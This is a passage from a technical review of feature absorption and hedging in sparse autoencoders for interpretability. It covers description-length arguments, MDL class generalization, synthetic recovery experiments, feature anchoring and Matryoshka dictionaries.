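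The tree's decoder and the absorbing decoder both have one vector per latent. The tree stores the direction for "animal" once, while the absorbing decoder repeats it in the vectors for "bird", "dog" and every other child. The repetition adds no vectors, so the tree's decoder needs fewer bits only because its child vectors are shorter. If the directions are at right angles and have length 1, repeating the "animal" direction increases the length of the "bird" vector to $\sqrt{2}$. At a fixed precision, that takes about half a bit more for each coordinate, or 384 bits for GPT-2's 768 coordinates.

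The sender sends those 384 bits only once. Over a million tokens, they come to less than 0.0004 bits per token, and over a billion they are negligible. A shared parent vector can therefore matter in a small dataset, where the amount of data can change which level of generality gives the shortest code. It makes hardly any difference in the very large datasets used for language models.

### Blocks of directions

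A later comparison includes the decoder and also the error that the autoencoder leaves. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, whose co-authors include Pearce and Sharkey, studied dictionaries made of blocks, each a small group of directions that switches on or off as a whole. Their description length per token has four parts:

$$\underbrace{\log_2 \binom{G}{k}}_{\text{which blocks}} + \underbrace{L(z)}_{\text{strengths}} + \underbrace{L(r)}_{\text{remaining error}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N} L(\text{dictionary})}_{\text{decoder}}$$

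Here $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The method encodes the remaining error with only enough bits to reach a chosen accuracy, so it can compare dictionaries even when they don't reconstruct equally well.

Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to identify which ones are active. For example, naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block contains three directions, naming the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 would take about 497 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error, but they need more numbers to specify a position inside each block.

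On activations from the image model DINOv3, one of the three block designs gave a shorter description than single-direction dictionaries at every width and sparsity tested. It did best with blocks of two to four directions, while a less constrained design did best with one to three. Fel and colleagues consider the overall trend more reliable than the exact sizes, because the differences near the minimum were small.

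Curve detection shows how a block can preserve a general concept. In the image model InceptionV1, single neurons and sparse autoencoder latents each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. One block of 16 directions was active for curves at every orientation, and the coordinates within it encoded the orientation. L0 counts each active coordinate, so a tight limit on it encourages many narrow latents, each with one direction. Describing a curve with a block takes only one label for "curve", followed by the details.

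This is a better case for counting bits than the animal example, because the general unit saves bits in every message. The saving depends on the specific concepts being positions within one small space, as orientations are. Birds, dogs and fish may each need several directions of their own, and if one block covered them all, each message would have to include coordinates that are irrelevant to most animals. Like Ayonrinde and colleagues, Fel and colleagues used description length only to compare finished dictionaries.

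### Training on code length

Ayonrinde and colleagues left training on description length to future work and suggested adding an entropy term to the loss. The idea is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. *Deep AutoRegressive Networks* (2013) traces it to Hinton and Zemel in 1994, and Ollivier (2014), in *Auto-encoders*, showed that adding an information term to the reconstruction error lets training minimise a tight upper bound on code length. *Minimum description length as an objective function for non-negative matrix factorization* (2019) applied a similar objective to a method that approximates a data table by the product of two smaller tables, and counted the description length of those tables as well as that of the errors.

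Newer objectives include parts of this cost. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each dictionary direction based on that direction's largest strength anywhere in the data, which the paper interprets as a penalty for introducing a new unit. Because the penalty depends on a maximum rather than a sum over inputs, its relative weight also falls as the data grow, and it does not directly reward a general unit.

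Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a design that adds random noise to each latent and penalises the information that passes through. They hoped the noise would erase fine distinctions and make the latents more general. But in the common version, which fixes the noise level, the code never adds the noise, and the information penalty reduces to half the sum of the squared activations. This version is therefore a top-k autoencoder with a squared penalty like the elastic net's.

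Adding the noise reduced the share of variance explained from 90% to about 33% in a small language model. Removing the information penalty recovered only 3.9% of the loss. The problem was mainly that the noise changed which latents made the top k. Two passes over the same token selected sets of latents with an overlap of 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.067 for random selection. The models with noise reconstruct too poorly to show whether an information penalty makes latents more general.

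The closest attempt for language models is *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its latents are either 0 or 1, so there are no activation strengths to encode, and one can estimate each latent's entropy from how often it is on in a batch. The loss adds up the reconstruction error, these entropies, and a penalty on the covariance between latents, which is meant to make the sum of the entropies a good estimate of the latents' joint entropy. The loss still measures reconstruction error as a distance instead of in bits, and it omits the bits needed to describe the decoder.

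Both added terms would probably encourage absorption. With the frequencies above, the covariance between "animal" and "bird" is 0.036, while the covariance between "bird" and "animal but not bird" has a magnitude of only 0.0024. Absorption therefore cuts the covariance penalty by a factor of 15. It also lowers the summed entropy.

At layer 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, Cho and colleagues found 3,882 latents with at least some interpretability, compared with 2,540 for a top-k autoencoder. The average interpretability score was lower, at 0.36 against 0.44 for the top-k autoencoder. At layer 5, the top-k autoencoder had more interpretable latents. The score is based only on tokens that strongly activate a latent, so it would not show that an "animal" latent never fires on birds.

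## When economy drops the specific concept instead

Minimizing description length can also favour the general concept over the specific one. Li and Abe used it for that purpose in *Generalizing Case Frames Using a Thesaurus and the MDL Principle* (1998). They wanted a program to learn from text which nouns a verb takes as its subject or object. If "bird", "crow" and "eagle" have all appeared as the subject of "fly", the program should accept "swallow" too, even if the text never mentions a swallow flying.

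### Levels of a thesaurus

Li and Abe start from a thesaurus in the form of a tree, with nouns as the leaves and classes of nouns above them. In their example, ANIMAL divides into BIRD (swallow, crow, eagle, bird) and INSECT (bug, bee, insect). A tree cut is a set of nodes that covers every noun exactly once, such as BIRD and INSECT, or BIRD and the three single insect words. Each node in the cut has a probability, which the nouns under it share equally. For a cut with $m$ nodes and a sample of $N$ nouns, the description length is

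$$\frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 N \;-\; \sum_{n}\log_2 P(n)$$

where the sum runs over the sample. The first term is the cost of the probabilities. There are only $m-1$ to send, because they add up to 1. Half of $\log_2 N$ bits is enough for each, since an estimate from $N$ observations has an error of around $1/\sqrt{N}$ and further digits would be meaningless. The second term is the cost of the nouns themselves.

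Their sample has ten subjects of "fly": "bird" four times, and "crow", "eagle" and "bee" twice each.

| Cut | Total bits | For the nouns | For the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words only | 29.19 | 19.22 | 9.97 |
| INSECT and single bird words | 29.03 | 22.39 | 6.64 |
| BIRD and single insect words | 28.20 | 23.22 | 4.98 |
| BIRD and INSECT | 28.05 | 26.39 | 1.66 |
| ANIMAL | 28.07 | 28.07 | 0 |

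The best cut, BIRD and INSECT, has no separate probability for any word, though it beats ANIMAL by only 0.02 bits. With ten more observations in the same proportions, single words would be best at 51.4 bits, compared with 54.9 for BIRD and INSECT and 56.1 for ANIMAL.

Suppose a class has two members, one accounting for 70% of its occurrences and the other for 30%. Telling the members apart takes 1 bit per occurrence if they are given equal probabilities, but $H(0.3) = 0.881$ bits if they are given their true shares. Splitting the class therefore saves about 0.119 bits per observation, but adds a probability that takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits to encode for $N$ observations. With 17 observations, splitting saves 2.02 bits and adds 2.04. With 18, it saves 2.14 and adds 2.08, so splitting shortens the total description from about $N = 18$. If the shares were 60/40, this would take 119 observations,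 and at 50/50 splitting would never shorten the description.

Merging deletes the information that crows and swallows appear with "fly" at different rates, though the code still identifies every noun. If the rates differ enough, the method keeps the words separate even when the sample is small. In another of Li and Abe's examples, BIRD has ten words and the sample has 100 subjects of "fly". The method merges the bird words if four of them occur 8, 2, 1 and 1 times, but keeps them separate if three occur 10, 3 and 1 times.

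On text from the *Wall Street Journal*, the results for "eat" were mostly sensible. The largest class of objects was "food", with a probability of 0.39. For "fly", however, the largest class was "entity", which included airplanes, flags and executives.

Wagner traced such results to sample size in *Enriching a Lexical Semantic Net with Selectional Preferences*, using about 2 million verb–object pairs from British texts. "Kill", with 3,352 objects, got about twenty separate classes of animal, including rodents, carnivores and bulls. "Murder", with 477, got "life form", although its objects are normally people. "Assassinate", with 79, got "entity". The bits needed to encode the nouns grow in proportion to the number of objects, $N$, while those needed for the probabilities grow only with $\log N$, so using many classes can reduce the total for a common verb but not for a rare one.

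Wagner wanted the variety of the nouns to determine the level instead, so Wagner multiplied the bits for the nouns by $C \log N / N$, where $C$ is a constant. With $C = 50$, the class for "kill" moved up to "life form" and the class for "murder" moved down to "person". But the weighted sum is no longer a code length, and the researcher has to choose $C$, which affects how general the classes are.

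Clark and Weir (2002), in *Class-Based Probability Estimation Using a Semantic Hierarchy*, also found that Li and Abe's method seemed to overgeneralize, at least on the task they used to compare methods. Their own method, which did better, moves up the hierarchy until a chi-square test shows a significant difference between the classes it would merge. Sample size still affects where it stops, because smaller differences become significant as the data grow.

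Researchers train sparse autoencoders on hundreds of millions of tokens, so most specific concepts would easily pass a threshold of 18 observations. But a latent takes far more bits to describe than a probability. At 7 bits per number, one decoder column for GPT-2 small takes 5,376 bits. If an extra latent saved the same 0.119 bits per occurrence, its concept would have to occur about 45,000 times to offset those bits. The usual training loss doesn't count the bits needed to describe the decoder, so it sets no such minimum. Instead, the researcher fixes the number of latents in advance, and some concepts may not get one.

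### Too few latents

In the two-concept example, 20% of inputs contain an animal other than a bird and 5% contain a bird. With two latents, this leads to absorption. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single latent on data with the same frequencies. The latent mostly followed the parent, but its encoder and decoder both also contained the child's direction, about a quarter as strongly.

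A short calculation gives the same figure. Leave out the biases, and let the latent use one vector of length 1 for both encoder and decoder, at an angle $\theta$ from "animal" towards "bird". The expected squared error is

$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. Here the right-hand side is 0.5, so $\theta$ is about 13 degrees and the child's share is $\tan\theta = 0.236$ of the parent's. The error falls from 0.050 for a pure "animal" latent to 0.038. A pure latent reconstructs dogs perfectly but leaves out the whole "bird" direction for every bird. A slight tilt reduces that large error by more than it adds to the small one.

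At this optimum, the reconstruction of a dog contains 0.22 of the "bird" direction, and the reconstruction of a bird contains only 0.28. The correct amounts are 0 and 1. The latent fires on every animal, so it would work as a detector of the general concept, but the specific concept has almost disappeared. As long as the parent sometimes occurs alone, the angle stays below 45 degrees, so the parent has the larger share however common the child is.

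A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove the mixture, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it is mixed. Penalty strength mattered for two concepts that were correlated but not nested. When the second concept was present in 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of inputs without it, the latent mixed them at a penalty weight of 0.001 but not at 0.1. A mixed latent also fires when the second concept occurs alone, which a strong penalty discourages. When the two percentages were swapped, the latent acquired a negative component of the second concept, and increasing the penalty didn't help. In both cases, adding a second latent solved the problem.

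Chanin and colleagues contrast hedging with absorption along these lines:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Latents | One for each concept | None for at least one concept |
| Relation between concepts | Hierarchical | Any correlation |
| Encoder and decoder of the parent's latent | Only the encoder changes | Both change in the same way |
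| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, where nobody knows the true concepts, they added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions on the same text. If an old latent contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They averaged this shift over all the old latents and subtracted the figure for 64 random directions. The result was much higher for dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but still above zero at 65,536, the largest width they tested.

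Some of this decline with width comes from the measurement method. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. In the wide dictionary, most old latents probably have little to do with any new one, which lowers the average even if hedging is severe where it occurs.

One of their examples is easier to interpret. They added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and after training, the new latent responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link a page to stylesheets and other files. Before then, the "rel" latent, which represents the more general concept, had apparently contained part of the more specific one.

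### Several children at once

A sparsity penalty can also remove specific concepts when several of them occur together. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues calculate how strong the penalty must be for this to happen. They call the result "absorption", but here the general concept absorbs the specific ones.

Let $v$ be the direction for "fruit", with length 1. Each kind of fruit has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where the vectors $r_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $v$ and to one another. The number $\alpha$ sets how much each kind differs from fruit in general. If $k$ kinds are present, the input is

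$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_i r_i$$

where the sum covers the kinds present. Suppose each active latent costs $\lambda$. A dictionary with one latent per kind reconstructs the input exactly, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only a "fruit" latent, active at strength $k$, leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$ and costs $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$ in total. The single latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

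For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the costs are:

| Kinds of fruit present | One latent per kind | "Fruit" latent only | Penalty above which "fruit" alone is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | None |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 0.3125 |

With one child present, both codes use one latent, but the general code has an extra error of $\alpha^2$. Using the parent alone is therefore never better at $k = 1$, whatever the penalty. This fits the spelling experiments, in which specific concepts took over some of the general concept's cases. Each token there is one word, so "short" and "small" never appear in the same token. But an image of a fruit bowl can contain several children of the same parent.

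If a dictionary had latents for "fruit" and for each kind of fruit, the optimal code at these settings would use the "apple" latent for a bowl containing an apple, alone or with a banana. If a pear were added, the code would use only the "fruit" latent. Someone relying on the "apple" latent to detect apples would miss the one in the bowl with all three fruits.

But the theorem compares only two dictionaries, and a wide enough dictionary can beat both. With three kinds of fruit, seven latents could cover every combination. Each input would need only one active latent, with no error and a total loss of 0.40. Ten kinds would need 1,023 latents. The threshold therefore shows only that a single "fruit" latent beats separate latents for each kind, not that it is the best solution overall.

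Zhang and colleagues first checked the threshold on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. They compared the two costs on random inputs and recorded the penalty at which the parent's code had the lower cost on half of the inputs with at least two children. This penalty was always within 5.3% of the prediction. The result confirms that the formula works for inputs with varying numbers of children, but the test used the same cost formulas as the theorem and didn't involve training.

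As a stronger test, they also trained top-k autoencoders on 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the change from children to parent came within one step of the predicted limit on active latents. The other four, all with 16 children, kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for what distinguishes the children.

The results for Pythia-160m are harder to connect to the theory. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that, across 50 families of nouns from WordNet, the higher a family's threshold, the fewer of its words would share the same strongest latent, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41. They attributed the mismatch mainly to family size and developed their comparison of decoder directions afterwards. When they controlled for family size, this new statistic gave correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They then fixed the method and applied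 it to new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly regrouped words didn't reproduce these correlations.

The new families make a chance result unlikely, but they don't test the threshold. The registered experiment presented one family word at a time, so $k$ was 1 and the theorem gives no threshold. Zhang and colleagues used family size in place of $k$. Once they control for family size, $\alpha^2$ is the main quantity that still varies, so the correlations show that latents are closer to a family's shared direction when its members are more alike. Other objectives might produce the same pattern.

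In another experiment, adding a family's shared direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to name the parent category. Adding a child's direction had the same median effect, so this result doesn't separate the general concept from the specific ones.

They also argue that hedging can't explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents are closely aligned (median cosine similarity 0.94). But Chanin and colleagues found that hedging changes both directions in the same way, so it would also leave them aligned. The 0.94 figure is better evidence against one child completely absorbing a parent, which would lower the similarity to about 0.71.

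### Width, penalty and co-occurrence

Limited width and a strong L0 penalty can each remove a specific concept, but under different conditions. In the example with animals and birds, the single mixed latent is active on 25% of inputs, so its L0 is 0.25. The absorbing dictionary has two latents, but they are never active together, so its L0 is also 0.25. It has no reconstruction error, compared with 0.038 for the mixed latent, so a stronger L0 penalty can't make the mixed latent preferable. "Bird" loses its latent here only if the dictionary has no room for it. When several kinds of fruit occur together, however, the penalty can favor "fruit" over "apple".

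*Sparse but Wrong* predicts that latents will mix concepts when the limit on active latents is too low. This also happened in its trained dictionaries, which had one latent for each of 50 correlated concepts. On average, 11 concepts were present. With a limit of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct directions, so training favoured the wrong directions and every latent contained a mixture. With a limit of 18, many latents were still correct. These concepts had no hierarchy, so the experiment shows that too much sparsity can blur concepts in general, without consistently favouring parents or children.

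The direction in which the limit changes during training also matters. Lowering it from 20 to 11 still produced the correct latents, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the latents worked best as inputs to simple classifiers at an L0 of about 200, while many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. That best value roughly agrees with the first-letter results for 65,000-latent dictionaries, where the main latent had a higher F1 score at an L0 of 160 than at 40 or 640.

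The amount of data matters directly only if the objective includes the dictionary's description length, as Li and Abe's does. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a concept's frequency matters because the number of latents is fixed. A latent for a common word such as "short" reduces the total error enough to be learned, and it can then absorb part of "starts with S". A rare word may get no latent of its own and be mixed into latents for related concepts. The same general latent could therefore miss its common children and be distorted by its rare ones. Narrowing the dictionary would reduce the first problem but, as Chanin and colleagues warn, make the second worse. The same trade-off applies to the small inner levels of nested dictionaries.

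## Synthetic tests of whether training reaches the predicted optimum

Calculating the lowest possible loss doesn't show that gradient descent will reach it. Nobody can check this directly in a language model, because nobody has a list of the true concepts. In synthetic data the true concepts are known, and training on the four-concept toy model did reach the absorbing dictionary. Plascencia tried a much larger synthetic problem and found that training produced neither absorption nor the true concepts.

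### The open problem

The experiment comes from *Math for AI safety* (MAIS; Levine, 2026), a collection of open problems. Classical theory shows that data determine a dictionary, up to the order and scaling of its units, if the true activations are exactly sparse and the concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Concepts in a real network violate these conditions because they tend to occur together. Levine asks more generally when every lowest-loss dictionary recovers the true directions, and when it merges concepts that co-occur.

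The theorem about two nested concepts mentioned earlier also comes from MAIS. For inputs $y$, activations $c$ and a dictionary $\Psi$, its exact sparse-coding loss is

$$F_\lambda(\Psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_c\; \tfrac12\lVert y - \Psi c\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert c\rVert_1\Big]$$

If the parent has direction $v_p$ and the child $v_c$, the best dictionary with two units of length 1 is

$$\psi_1 = v_p, \qquad \psi_2 = \frac{v_p + v_c}{\lVert v_p + v_c\rVert}$$

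Problem MAIS-O43 is whether trained autoencoders also merge nested concepts in this way when there are many such concepts. An autoencoder has to use the activations its encoder computes in one step, so its loss for a given dictionary cannot be lower than $F_\lambda$.

### 256 concepts in 64 dimensions

The protocol gives 256 concepts random directions in 64 dimensions and arranges them in 128 pairs, of which a chosen share are nested. Every concept except a nested child is present in 1 of 32 inputs. A nested child is present only when both its own draw and its parent's succeed, which happens in 1 of 1,024 inputs. Concept strengths vary between 1 and 2. The autoencoder is the basic design with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, trained for 200,000 updates, each computed from all 262,144 training inputs.

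The protocol also defines the outcomes in advance:

- **Recovery:** every concept can have a latent of its own whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the concept's direction.
- **Merge:** some active latent has a decoder direction $u$ with $\lVert u - \alpha v_i - \beta v_k\rVert \leq 0.05$ for two concepts $i$ and $k$ and weights $\alpha, \beta \geq 0.1$, and its similarity to each of the two is at most 0.9.

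For two directions at right angles, the theorem's joint unit has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it counts as a merge. Plascencia used the theorem's solution as a test case for the code that detects merges.

The full grid has 165 settings, which combine eleven shares of nested pairs, five penalties and three widths. Plascencia ran ten of them under the exact protocol, with 20 random starts each. None of the 200 fits recovered the concepts or contained a merge. Six of the settings show the pattern. The numbers of active latents and concepts follow from the reported densities.

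| Pairs nested | Penalty | Latents | Concepts matched | Median best similarity | Latents active | Concepts present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 256 | 0.1% | 0.57 | 78 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 115 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 122 | 6.1 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 115 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 120 | 6.1 |

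Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with a squared error of at most about 0.1% of the input's squared length. But the share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the share of concepts that were present, an outcome Plascencia calls the diffuse phase. Very few latents matched a concept, although they had learned something, since 256 random directions would give a median best similarity of only about 0.34.

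The number of active latents also shows that the encoder was part of the problem, because it was not computing the best activations even for the learned dictionary. In 64 dimensions, the best activations under an L1 penalty never need more than 64 active latents, but the average count was above 64 in all ten settings. The count includes every activation above $10^{-8}$, though, so many of the extra ones may have been tiny.

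### More training and smaller batches

Plascencia tested two ordinary explanations at the setting with the best alignment. The first was that training had stopped too early. Doubling it to 400,000 updates raised the median best similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729, and there were still no recoveries or merges.

The other possible cause was the unusual optimizer, since researchers normally train on small random batches. With batches of 4,096 inputs, the median reached 0.739 after about 60,000 updates and then stayed there. Training this way was 64 times faster, so Plascencia could run all 165 settings. Another 3,300 fits produced no recovery and no merge. A third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 concepts, but among the rest no setting matched more than 4.6% of concepts on average.

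These checks make a simple training fault unlikely. They are less informative about other data because every fit used the same draw of 256 directions, and all fits with the same share of nested pairs used the same training inputs.

### Differences from earlier toy models

The most important result for absorption is that the autoencoder failed to recover the concepts even when all of them were independent, so nesting can't have caused the failure. Unlike the four-concept toy model, the experiment also had no working baseline, because there was never a clean latent for a parent that a child's latent could have taken over from.

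Nesting also made the children rarer. In the toy model the child was present in 5% of inputs, about 50 times as often as a nested child here, and the saving from absorption is proportional to that frequency. If the directions in each pair were at right angles, merging all 128 pairs would lower the L1 total of the true dictionary by less than 2%. Plascencia notes that the design can't separate the effects of dependence and rarity, and proposes a version that holds the frequency fixed.

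Strict thresholds explain little of the failure to recover concepts, since even at a similarity of 0.90 the best setting recovered an average of 34 out of 256. The thresholds could matter more for merges. A child's latent that contains an amount $\delta$ of the parent has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to the child, which is below 0.9 only if $\delta$ is above about 0.48. The toy run in which the child sometimes occurred alone had a $\delta$ of about a third, so it would not have counted as a merge. A latent that mixed three concepts would not have counted either.

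The problem was also more crowded, with about eight concepts present at once when none were nested, compared with an average of 0.4 in the toy model. Crowding alone doesn't rule out recovery. Levine describes a compressed sensing result that, if the dictionary is known, $s$ active concepts out of $m$ are recoverable once the number of dimensions exceeds some multiple of $s \log(m/s)$. Plascencia's problem has 64 dimensions, and the expression is about 28. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder problem by this measure. It has 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, so the expression is about 101. A top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the concepts when all were equally frequent.

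The other three designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered almost none of the concepts, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the batch version of top-k, only 3 latents matched any of the 3,200 concepts with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves training with fewer alternatives to the true concepts. When concept frequencies were realistic and very unequal, top-k recovered 43% of the concepts and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Rare child concepts would therefore probably be among the last to get their own latents.

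The plain L1 design may therefore be a large part of Plascencia's result. Another reason, which applies to sparse autoencoders generally, is that their nearly linear encoder is probably too simple to learn the usual solutions of sparse coding, the only ones with a practical theory of when recovery is possible (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). But a stronger encoder isn't enough by itself. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested one that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor latents, and when they packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its latents got worse.

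Their benchmark is the closer comparison for hierarchy. It has 16,384 concepts, 10,880 of them in trees, and it raises the child concepts' probability of occurring so that nesting doesn't make them rarer. In the best of its dictionaries, which had 4,096 latents, the latents detected their closest concepts with an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. Latents can therefore align fairly well with concepts in a large hierarchy. The scores don't isolate absorption, because a dictionary with a quarter as many latents as concepts will also show feature hedging.

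### Perfect reconstruction without true concepts

Tang and colleagues explain how a dictionary can reconstruct its inputs without containing any of the concepts behind them. They assume that concepts are so rare that usually at most one is present. If $w_d$ is the direction of concept $d$, an autoencoder then has zero loss exactly when

$$w_d = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} w_d) \quad \text{for every } d$$

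where $\sigma$ is the activation function. This requires each concept to come out correctly, but places no condition on which latents produce it. With more latents than concepts, many dictionaries qualify.

Two concepts with orthogonal directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are enough to show this. Three ReLU latents with tied weights along $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_2-f_1)/\sqrt2$ perfectly reconstruct any non-negative mixture of the two concepts, yet no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 to either concept.

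An L1 penalty can distinguish this dictionary from the true one, because a concept that appears alone has an L1 term of 1.41 instead of 1. The basic loss that Tang and colleagues analyse has no L1 term. Plascencia's loss does, but with a penalty weight of 0.003, the difference of 0.41 changes the loss by only about 0.001. A penalty this small can determine which dictionary is best while giving training very little push towards it. This is consistent with the training curves, in which the reconstruction error collapsed within a few thousand updates and the L1 term then fell extremely slowly.

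### Absorption as a partial minimum

Training can also stop at one of the partial minima described earlier, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. In the simplest example from Tang and colleagues, there are two latents for two concepts, but the first fires on both and the second never fires. The first latent's decoder column is the average of the two concept directions, so each concept is reconstructed as an equal mixture of both, and the total squared error is 1.

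Their Theorem 3.6 generalises the example. Suppose each concept activates exactly one latent, some latent responds to several concepts, and an encoder can produce this arrangement. Then the arrangement has a partial minimum with a positive loss. Theorem 3.8 generalises the earlier result about dog breeds. If an encoder can give every parent one latent that fires on all its children, another encoder can move at least one child of any parent to a latent of its own. By Theorem 3.6, the new arrangement has a partial minimum as long as some latent still covers several concepts.

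A partial minimum is a weaker condition than a local minimum, since changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the loss. Tang and colleagues have some evidence that training gets stuck. On Llama 3.1 8B, restarting latents that had stopped firing led to a lower final loss. This supports the account of dead latents but doesn't test absorption.

The theorem also uses a different kind of parent concept from the two-concept proof. In that proof, "animal" has its own direction, which is present along with "bird". In the theorem, "dog" is just the set of breeds. The dictionary intended as the best solution has one latent for each breed, so escaping from the partial minimum would separate the remaining three breeds without restoring a latent for dogs in general.

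### Anchoring latents to known directions

The remedy that Tang and colleagues propose is feature anchoring. They choose $k$ known directions $a_1, \dots, a_k$, assign each to a latent, and add a penalty for moving that latent's encoder row $e_i$ or decoder column $d_i$ away from it:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{anchor}} \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\lVert e_i - a_i\rVert_2^2 + \lVert d_i - a_i\rVert_2^2\right)$$

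On real data, where the true directions are unknown, they use the average activations of a labelled class, scaled to length 1.

The test used synthetic data with 1,000 independent concepts in 768 dimensions and counted only concepts without an anchor. Recovery at a threshold of 0.95 rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for top-k autoencoders and from 84.8% to 89.4% for batch top-k autoencoders. It stayed at zero for plain ReLU autoencoders, though their average best match rose from 0.205 to 0.246.

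A separate test showed a far larger gain for ReLU autoencoders, from 0% to 85.5% with 100 anchors, but the average best match was only 0.292. If 85.5% of concepts had been above 0.95, the average would have been at least 0.81, so the 85.5% figure can't refer to the same threshold.

On CLIP image embeddings, 30 anchors raised recovery from 0% to about 24%. The "true" directions in this test were class averages. Similar classes may have nearly the same average, so one anchored latent could count as a match for several directions.

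None of these tests measured absorption, but the two-concept proof suggests that anchoring the parent should help. With an amount of absorption $\delta$, the parent's encoder row is $f_1 - \delta f_2$, so anchoring it to $f_1$ adds $\lambda_{\mathrm{anchor}}\delta^2$ to the loss. The sparsity term falls by $\lambda p_{11}\delta$, and the total is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\lambda_{\mathrm{anchor}}}$$

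With birds in 5% of inputs, a sparsity weight of 0.02 and an anchor weight of 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.005, and the "animal" latent fires on birds at almost full strength. The disadvantage is that someone has to know the parent concept beforehand and have labelled examples of it. Those examples would also be enough to train a linear probe.

### Sparsity as a cause of absorption

Both studies limit the claim that sparsity causes absorption. In Plascencia's experiment, nested concepts and a sparsity penalty were not enough to produce the merged latents that the theorem predicts. In Tang and colleagues' analysis, an absorption-like arrangement can persist without an L1 penalty, although the activation function still keeps the latents sparse.

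Neither result conflicts with the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 and in their toy model. Predictions about the best dictionary can also hold after training. Zhang and colleagues found in *HiPACE* that top-k autoencoders on small synthetic hierarchies mostly switched from children to parent near the predicted limit. The evidence best supports the claim that, once latents roughly match concepts, a sparsity objective favours leaving the parent's latent off. The proof doesn't predict whether training reaches that match or how much absorption follows.

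A more direct test would start with a design, perhaps top-k, that can recover the independent concepts in Plascencia's data, and then nest the pairs without making the children rarer. Any absorption that then appeared would be due to the hierarchy.

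## Nested and tree-structured dictionaries that keep general concepts

In a standard autoencoder, absorption doesn't make the reconstruction worse. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder trains on several reconstructions at once, some of which use only the earlier latents in the dictionary. If a general latent among the earlier ones stays off, later latents can't compensate for it in those reconstructions.

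### Reconstruction from nested prefixes

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of increasing dictionary sizes. For Gemma 2 2B, they used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each of these prefixes contains all the smaller ones. A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 latents once, and BatchTopK selects the active ones.
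2. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the active latents among the first 2,048, and the squared error goes into the loss.
3. The decoder adds the active latents up to number 6,144, and the new error goes into the loss too. The same happens for each of the remaining sizes.

If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i \leq m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

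where the last term is a standard addition that keeps latents from going permanently silent.

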